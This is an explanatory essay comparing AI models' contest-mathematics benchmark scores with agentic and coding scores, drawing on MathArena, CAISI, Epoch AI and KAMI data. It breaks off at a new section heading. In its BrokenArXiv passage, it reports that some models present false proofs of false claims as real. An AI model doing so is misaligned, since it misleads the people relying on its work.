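Models have quickly reached high scores on several of AIME's successors. In August 2025, MathArena created Apex, a set of 12 contest problems that four leading models had failed on every attempt. The best score on Apex is now 80%. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the best model available before the contest scored just under 5%, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 problems.

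FrontierMath was meant to stay difficult for longer than AIME. It has 350 problems, from advanced undergraduate to research level, and only 12 are public. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reported record scores of 29% on the first three tiers and 10% on Tier 4, the 50 hardest problems. A year later, OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves almost no room for improvement. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the questions and solutions for 30 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so the test is only partly held out for its own models.

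MathArena now takes its questions from recent research papers. ArXivMath asks for a final answer, BrokenArXiv asks the model to prove a claim that is actually false, and ArXivLean asks for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. MathArena replaces the first two sets monthly and the third quarterly, which limits contamination. These were the latest scores in Dekoninck and colleagues' comparison, from before the November releases:

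| Test | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath, October 2026 | 90.4% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| BrokenArXiv, October 2026 | 80.2% | 77.8% | 39.8% |
| ArXivLean, September 2026 | 35.8% | 47.2% | 39.6% |

ArXivMath is already getting easy for the best model, although 25 of its 57 questions in August came from papers that had settled an open problem. Across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath and FrontierMath Tier 4 have a correlation of 0.95.

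BrokenArXiv asks models to prove false claims, which separates them in a way that a final-answer test can't. A model gets full credit for pointing out that the claim is false, two thirds for admitting that it can't prove it, and nothing for presenting a false proof as real. Gemini 4 Argon beats Opus 5.5 on ArXivMath, but on BrokenArXiv it scores below the 66.7% that a model would get by always admitting that it can't prove the claim.

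The new tests also overlap more with agentic work than AIME did. Since August 2026, MathArena has run models in coding agents, with Python and algebra software but no internet access. On ArXivLean, a model can edit its proof files and run the checker before it submits, much as a coding agent edits a program and runs its tests. Opus 5.5 leads on ArXivLean but trails GPT-6.1 Sol on the other two tests, and Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that its stronger coding may explain the difference.

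## Do mathematics and agentic rankings disagree when one body runs both?

A model's mathematics score and its agentic score often come from different testers, who use different prompts, scaffolds and limits. If the two scores rank models differently, the cause may be the testing rather than the models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, avoids much of this problem because it runs both kinds of test on the same models. Three of its reports, from December 2025 to July 2026, include enough scores to compare the two rankings. They disagree in all three reports, though usually over one or two models.

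### The test set-up

CAISI takes its mathematics questions from public contests. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 problems from a mock AIME by OTIS, an olympiad training programme. SMT 2025 has 58 problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, and PUMaC 2024 has 55 from a Princeton contest.

On the agentic side, SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can repair real faults from 12 open-source projects. CAISI uses 489 of these faults, all public. It built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private. In PortBench, the agent has to rewrite a command-line tool, which is a program that people run by typing a command, in another programming language. For instance, it might have to port a file-search tool from Python to Rust. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version and scores it by the percentage it passes. A port that handles ordinary searches but fails on unusual file names would get partial credit.

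Every model works in the same simple scaffold, the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect, a software package for testing models. Each also gets the same budget. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines the budget in weighted tokens:

$$B = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,I$$

Here $O$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $U$ is the number of new tokens it reads, and $I$ is all its input, including the history that the scaffold resends at every step. The limit is 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and 1 million for PortBench. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens, reads 300,000 new ones and receives 20 million input tokens in total. It uses 100,000 + 69,000 + 400,000 = 569,000 weighted tokens, which is over the limit for SWE-bench Verified but within it for PortBench.

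### Seven models in December 2025

In December 2025, CAISI published scores for seven models as part of an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In this table, $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Rank | SWE-bench Verified | Rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 1 | 63.0% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
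| Kimi K2 Thinking | 84.3% | 2 | 56.2% | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.6% | 3 | 54.8% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 73.3% | 4 | 44.6% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss | 72.9% | 5 | 42.6% | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 6 | 66.7% | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.3% | 7 | 25.4% | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns these differences into one number. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ models without ties,

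$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.46.$$

The relationship looks weak mainly because of Opus 4, which is sixth in mathematics and first in software repair and so contributes 25 of the 30 in the sum. The other six models fall in the same order on both tests, so their correlation is 1. The probability of six models matching like that by chance is 1 in 720. Choosing which model to drop after seeing the results makes a perfect match more likely, but the chance is still no more than about 1 in 100.

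In this group, mathematics scores were a good guide to software repair for every model except one. That exception matters a lot to anyone choosing a coding agent, because the best model at software repair placed second from last on OTIS-AIME.

Seven models are too few for firm conclusions, however. Three of the six whose rankings agree are successive DeepSeek models, and a developer's newer models tend to be better at most things. Some margins are also small. Opus 4's 3.7-point lead over GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified could be luck, and swapping the two would raise the correlation to 0.64.

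The pattern also depends on which tests are compared. OTIS-AIME has a correlation of 0.45 with Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI ran on the same models. Leaving out Opus 4 raises the correlation only to 0.64, because gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model (one that anyone can download and run), also ranks differently on the two tests. It is fifth in mathematics and second on Cybench.

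### Four models in May 2026

The next comparison comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026). All the scores except the last row are percentages.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
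| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Overall ability (Elo) | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

GPT-5.5 is first or tied for first on every test, and GPT-5.4 mini is last or tied for last on nearly all of them. The mathematics and agentic rankings differ in how they order the two models in between. DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, by one to five points, but loses to it on all three agentic tests, by five to 16 points. Again, a Claude model is better at agentic work than its mathematics scores suggest.

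### Five models in July 2026

CAISI's July assessment covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic models. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 |
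| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 |
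| ExploitBench (hacking) | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – |
| FrontierScience | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |

The five models score within 3 points of each other on OTIS-AIME, but their PortBench scores span 38 points. GLM-5.2 leads Opus 4.8 by 1.5 points on the mathematics test and trails it by 19 on the porting test.

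Only the PortBench gap in this apparent reversal is solid, at about three standard errors. The OTIS-AIME scores are consistent with seven attempts at each of the 30 questions, which would make GLM-5.2's lead three answers out of 210. That is about one standard error, even before allowing for chance in which 30 questions are on the test. OTIS-AIME is too easy to show whether GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are equally good at contest mathematics or one is far better.

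The mathematics ranking may also depend on the prompt. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplies for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A drop of that size would put GLM-5.2 at roughly 89% to 94% on OTIS-AIME, below Opus 4.8. Z.ai's launch figures, reported by Dataconomy, also put GLM-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in mathematics, with 99.2% on AIME 2026.

Harder tests suggest that some of these differences in mathematics are real. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, where V4 Pro scores 89.8% and Opus 4.6 scores 75.3%. On Apex, a set of contest problems that MathArena chose for their difficulty, V4 Pro leads by 38.3% to 34.5%. DeepSeek gave its own model a special mathematics prompt asking for a rigorous proof of each answer, so the true gap may be smaller.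 Even so, saturation does not easily explain a 14.5-point lead in mathematics alongside a 16-point deficit on PortBench.

Rankings also differ between agentic tests. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 17 on PortBench, although both are software tests that CAISI ran in the same scaffold. A buyer choosing between them would need to know which kind of software work the agent will do.

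### One ability score from many tests

CAISI combines all its results into a single ability score with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both by finding the values that best fit all the results together, which covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in the May report. Tasks that few models solve get high difficulty estimates, and the models that solve them get high ability estimates. The five domains (hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) count equally.

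CAISI then converts ability to an Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about three times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts a 76% chance of success for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5, which is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro.

With a single $\theta$ for each model, the formula can't represent a model that is better at mathematics and worse at software. Whichever model has the higher ability is supposed to have the better chance on every task. When models have taken the same tests, their order in this kind of fit depends only on their weighted average scores. A simple average of the nine tests in the May table, with equal weight for each domain, comes to 70.7% for Opus 4.6 and 63.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are the sources of the gap:

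| Domain | Opus 4.6's lead in the domain | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | 17.0 points | 3.4 |
| Hacking | 14.0 points | 2.8 |
| Software | 10.5 points | 2.1 |
| Science | −0.5 points | −0.1 |
| Mathematics | −2.7 points | −0.5 |

The whole deficit comes from abstract puzzles and agentic work. On mathematics and science alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro would rank above Opus 4.6. CAISI's full fit uses more benchmarks than this comparison, but its overall figure must also depend heavily on how many agentic tests the suite includes.

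### Two months behind or eight

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, because its ability score was similar to GPT-5's, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's own figures made the model look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek itself more modestly put V4 Pro "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models in reasoning, and wrote that the model approached Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, in its internal agent tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* called this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. The disagreement is therefore between a lag of three to six months and a lag of eight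 months.

Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. Both organisations measured V4 Pro at 90% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. But DeepSeek's report leaves out ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which V4 Pro does badly, and DeepSeek could not have run PortBench. V4 Pro does better on the agentic tests in DeepSeek's report. It comes within 0.2 points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and beats it by nearly five on Toolathlon, which tests work with many different tools. The same table also includes a less flattering result, with V4 Pro seven points behind GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

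Contamination is harder to assess. All three mathematics contests took place before DeepSeek and Z.ai released these models, so any of the models could have trained on the problems. SWE-bench Verified is also public, but PortBench is not, so a model that had memorised public coding tasks should fall further behind on PortBench. Comparing gaps in points would be misleading because SWE-bench Verified scores are closer to the maximum. The odds from CAISI's formula give a rough test if average scores are treated as chances of success. Opus 4.6's odds are 1.3 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 times on PortBench, which is consistent with contamination. Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so GLM-5.2 shows no sign of contamination. Neither result is strong evidence, because PortBench scores have standard errors of four or five points.

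The scaffold and budget account for some of the gap. DeepSeek measured 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified with its own software, which gave the model a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps. CAISI measured 74%. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.6 are 80.8% and 79%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's, probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token limits. The drop seems to be about five points larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro than for Opus 4.6, which would explain nearly all of the gap between them on SWE-bench Verified. A difference of the same size would explain about a third of the 16-point gap on PortBench. Using the same scaffold for every model is fair in one sense, but it may suit some models better than others.

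### Objections to CAISI's method and interests

In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also disputed CAISI's claim that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, because the gap on Artificial Analysis's index had stayed roughly constant.

CAISI has a stake in the answer. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The government has since renamed the centre, whose remit includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation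 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

CAISI's reports describe two steps that address such suspicions. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did well. It also checked that it was running the Chinese models properly by reproducing the scores their developers had reported, on GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek V4 Pro and on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 for GLM-5.2.

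Both answers are reasonable but incomplete. A suite chosen in advance can still favour the skills its designers care about, and CAISI has a mandate to care about hacking. The reproduced scores all come from question-and-answer tests, so they don't show that the Chinese models were at their best in CAISI's agent scaffold. Outsiders can't check PortBench because its tasks are private, and as of May CAISI had not published the detailed description it had promised.

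Some of CAISI's findings don't suit a political agenda. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. In July, CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and rated its overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. The lag was eight months in April and six in June, which fits the steady gap described by The Decoder better than a widening one.

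CAISI's results gave less support to Z.ai's claims about coding. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%. Users may have been happier with it than that score suggests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release and judged that it had "stood up to the hype". However, they liked it for its speed and simplicity, which PortBench doesn't measure.

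### Reports since July 2026

CAISI's later assessments of Chinese models cover only hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two bodies tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on a simulated attack on a company network. The model completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The July table is therefore still CAISI's most recent comparison of mathematics and agentic work, and the models that lead both kinds of test in December 2026 are all newer than it.

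## Do all benchmarks measure one general ability?

Each of CAISI's tables covers a few models, and one or two of them account for most of the disagreement. In larger collections of results, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, whatever the benchmarks test. This pattern is the strongest evidence against a large divergence between mathematics and agentic scores.

### How closely benchmarks agree

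Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using the same rank correlation as in the CAISI example. The median correlation was 0.73 for all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The last two figures are swapped in Epoch AI's notes on method, but only the order given here fits its conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

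Other collections of benchmarks show a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

Even with these correlations, two benchmarks will often rank a pair of models in opposite orders. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, this happens for about one pair in four at a rank correlation of 0.68, and one in five at 0.79. Some of the correlations also rest on very little data, because the comparison included any two benchmarks with at least five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

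### What release dates do to a correlation

Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus a separate strength or weakness on that test. If general ability has variance $V_g$ across the models, and the separate part has variance $V_s$ on each test, the correlation between the tests is

$$r = \frac{V_g}{V_g + V_s}.$$

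Suppose the separate part of each score has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the models come from several years and their general ability has a standard deviation of 12 points, the correlation is 144/(144 + 16) = 0.9. If they all came out within a few months and their general ability has a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. The correlation is lower only because general ability varies less, since the tests and the size of the models' particular strengths are the same in both cases.

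Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates a benchmark covers affects the correlations in its own figures. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which raises their correlations with other benchmarks, while another benchmark in the set covers only models released since December 2024. The higher correlations are the right ones for tracking progress over several years, but a buyer choosing between current models can expect the benchmarks to disagree more.

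Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. He took 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and short programs, and subtracted the scores predicted from each model's release date. The share of variance along the main dimension fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between tests was still 0.71. So the general improvement in newer models explains only part of the agreement among these tests, none of which was agentic.

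Krakauer also found that the main dimension's share of the variance fell to 64% among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This would fit with skills becoming less correlated, but the figure comes from four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions. The largest dimension would therefore account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

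### One index from many benchmarks

Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, is close to CAISI's:

$$\text{predicted score} = \sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b])$$

$C_m$ is the model's ability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$, which CAISI's formula lacks, describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 155 should score 73% and one with an ability of 160 should score 88%. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

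The index is too imprecise to rank the leading models. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had an ECI of 161.6 (90% interval 158.9 to 164.7), and GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4).

### General ability and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis can reveal patterns that a single score would miss. Each model can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with its mathematics score on one axis and its coding score on the other, both rescaled to have the same spread. If the scores are positively correlated, the dots form a long cloud. The first principal component is the direction along the cloud, from models bad at both to models good at both. The second runs across the cloud and separates models that are relatively better at mathematics from those that are relatively better at coding.

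If the correlation is $r$, the first component accounts for $(1+r)/2$ of the variance and the second for $(1-r)/2$. When $r$ is 0.68, the shares are 84% and 16%. More benchmarks give more components, each at right angles to the earlier ones and covering as much of the remaining variance as possible.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the ECI. The first component had about half the variance, and the main benchmarks all had positive weights in it, including a mock AIME (0.28) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23). Contest mathematics and software repair therefore both count towards the general component. The second component was only borderline significant compared with what random numbers would produce. These were its largest weights:

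| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

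The five models at the positive end were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, which explains the name "Claudiness". GPT-5 was at the other extreme, followed by GPT-4o mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini. Opus 4 was also the exception to the pattern in CAISI's seven-model comparison.

The first component's weights are all positive, so any component at right angles to it must have weights of both signs. The second component's negative weights are therefore not evidence that agentic skill harms mathematics. A high score on the second component means that a model is better at agentic work, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The score depends on more than mathematical ability. GPT-4o is near GPT-5's end although it is poor at mathematics, probably because it is even weaker as an agent. Neither AIME nor SWE-bench Verified has one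 of the largest weights, so the component mainly contrasts computer use with vision and research mathematics.

Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI kept only models with at least eight scores and estimated the rest from the five most similar models. The estimates may have strengthened the general component, because they follow patterns already in the data. They may also have strengthened the Claude pattern if the models most similar to a Claude model were other Claude models.

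### Claude's mathematics since 2025

Epoch AI later built separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering. For each version, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability using only the benchmarks in that subject. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI scales both versions to rise at the same pace as the general index, so they can't show whether models as a whole are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

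Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported in May that this pattern had held across most generations of Claude, but that the mathematics gap might be narrowing, because the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within a point of their general index.

The gap had been large. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 77% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.2 scored 74%, but on FrontierMath Tier 4 Opus 4.5 scored 5% and GPT-5.2 scored 32%. The table tracks Tier 4 scores through later models. The first four rows come from Epoch AI's pages *Claude Opus 4.5*, *Claude Opus 4.6*, *Claude Opus 4.7* and *Claude Opus 4.8*, each of which includes a recent OpenAI model for comparison. The last row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

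| Claude model | Release | Tier 4 | OpenAI model's release | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5% | October 2025 | 20% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | December 2025 | 46% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 32% | March 2026 | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 56% | April 2026 | 78% |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | April 2026 | about 75% |

Opus 4.5 and the OpenAI model beside it had almost the same general index, 152 and 151, but very different Tier 4 scores. The gap on this test closed unevenly. The OpenAI model's odds of solving a problem were nearly five times Claude's in the first row and two to three times Claude's in the next three, before Fable 5 took the lead.

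Fable 5 also no longer leaned towards software. The Decoder reported that it scored 161 on both the general and software indexes, while Opus 5 scored 159 on the general index and 161 on the software index. But some later models still show the old pattern. In Lee's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on mathematics but not on software engineering, and in MathArena's October results, Opus 5.5 was ten points behind GPT-6.1 Sol on ArXivMath. Tier 4 scores can no longer settle whether the pattern persists, because the best score is now 100%.

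### Models with several abilities

The usual extension of CAISI's formula gives each model $i$ several abilities $\theta_{ik}$ and lets each task $j$ weight them differently:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}\,\theta_{ik} - \delta_j\Big)$$

Suppose model A has abilities of 2 in mathematics and 1 in agentic work, and model B has the reverse. On a purely mathematical task of difficulty 1, A succeeds 73% of the time and B 50%. On a purely agentic task of the same difficulty, the success rates are reversed.

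Different axes would fit the same scores equally well. One could describe A and B by their average ability, which is the same for both, and by the difference between their mathematical and agentic abilities, instead of by each ability separately. Epoch AI's result has roughly this form, with one general component and one contrast. Researchers can't tell from scores alone which description is closer to how the models work, so those who fit several axes have to add assumptions.

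The number of abilities found also depends on the models and tests analyzed. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method, points out that one 2023 study found three factors, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The study that found three used only 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). If every model has a skill, or every model lacks it, the skill causes no variation in scores and won't appear as a factor. This is starting to happen with AIME, on which the leading models now have nearly equal scores.

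ADeLe avoids this by fixing its list of 18 abilities in advance, including reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. It rates how much of each ability a question demands, then works out how a model's success changes as the demands rise. The resulting profile can predict the model's results on new kinds of task. Given one question a model solved and one it failed, ADeLe rated the solved question as easier for that model between 73% and 85% of the time across 15 models, compared with 50% for random guessing. None of those models is newer than January 2025, and the ADeLe Team says the method needs updating for more powerful models and agents, so it doesn't yet show how separate agentic ability is from other abilities.

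### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so developers can only raise that ability, and all the scores rise with it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything.

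In a deep world, a model that improves at mathematics should also improve at office tasks, even if its developer has not worked on them. In a contingent world, it would improve at office tasks only if its developer had worked on those too.

Epoch AI counts the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on training for particular skills to be stronger evidence, though such training might also generalise well. Limite, the small model that reaches 94% on AIME but misreads ordinary requests, shows that a developer can improve mathematics largely without improving other abilities, at least at that size. Fable 5 is harder to interpret because Anthropic may have worked specifically on mathematics, or a general improvement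 may have raised its mathematics scores too.

A more direct test would be to find an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and check whether its scores correlate with the general component. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) did something similar with scores on 12 benchmarks intended to measure physical understanding. The first component of those scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the first component of a set of general tests. This may support the deep view, but developers also train models on images and video, so physical understanding may not be unusual enough. Epoch AI notes that outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual because they don't know what is in the training data.

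### KAMI's office chores

The Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI) is fairly close to the proposed test. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on routine tasks such as sorting files, searching text and pulling figures from spreadsheets and databases. A program filled each of 19 task templates with random values 30 times, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Most configurations ran the full set eight times, for a total of 4,560 attempts each.

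Roig concluded that standard rankings predict such work poorly and that newer models are not always better at it. The clearest examples are Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024 and the Qwen3 models in this table in April 2025. Alibaba reported the AIME scores itself, presumably with thinking turned on.

| Model | AIME 2025 | KAMI, thinking on | KAMI, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
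| Qwen3-235B | 81.5% | – | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.9% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.5% | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.6% | 50.5% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.0% | – | 71.1% |

Qwen3-4B beats the much larger Qwen2.5-72B by 51 points on AIME but trails it by 21 on KAMI, even with thinking on. This could not happen if both tests measured one general ability equally. However, the three Qwen3 models in the table that have a KAMI score with thinking on rank in the same order on both tests.

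Some of Roig's claims go further than his data. He writes that none of the original Qwen3 models was better than Qwen2.5-72B, but Qwen3-30B scored slightly higher with thinking on. He ran the largest original Qwen3 model only with thinking off, though its AIME score would have come from running it with thinking on. A July 2025 update of that model came first on KAMI with about 88%.

Roig also wrote that even an aggregate of many benchmarks "fails as a useful gauge" of routine agentic work. In his tables, KAMI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index have a moderate rank correlation of 0.56 across 24 models. Two thirds of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, which both did much better on KAMI than on the index.

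KAMI scores correlate far less with those on another agentic test, the telephone-support tasks of τ²-Bench, with a correlation of only 0.06 across 18 models. All 18 scored between 10% and 35% on those tasks, and such a narrow range lowers the correlation, but the result still suggests that "agentic ability" is more than one ability too.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which created KAMI and wants businesses to adopt it as a standard, so the company benefits if public leaderboards look unreliable. He did publish his scores, so readers can check his claims. The sample is a bigger limitation, because it consists mostly of small open-weight models and includes only one proprietary model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Roig's error bars also reflect only the variation between runs and leave out the uncertainty from using just 19 templates.

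## What goes wrong when a strong reasoner uses tools?

AIME and Roig's office tasks differ in so many ways that a gap between a model's scores on them could have many causes. A cleaner experiment keeps the problem the same and changes only how the model gets the facts. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with school word problems that leading models almost always solve when the prompt contains all the facts.

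### Word problems with the facts taken out

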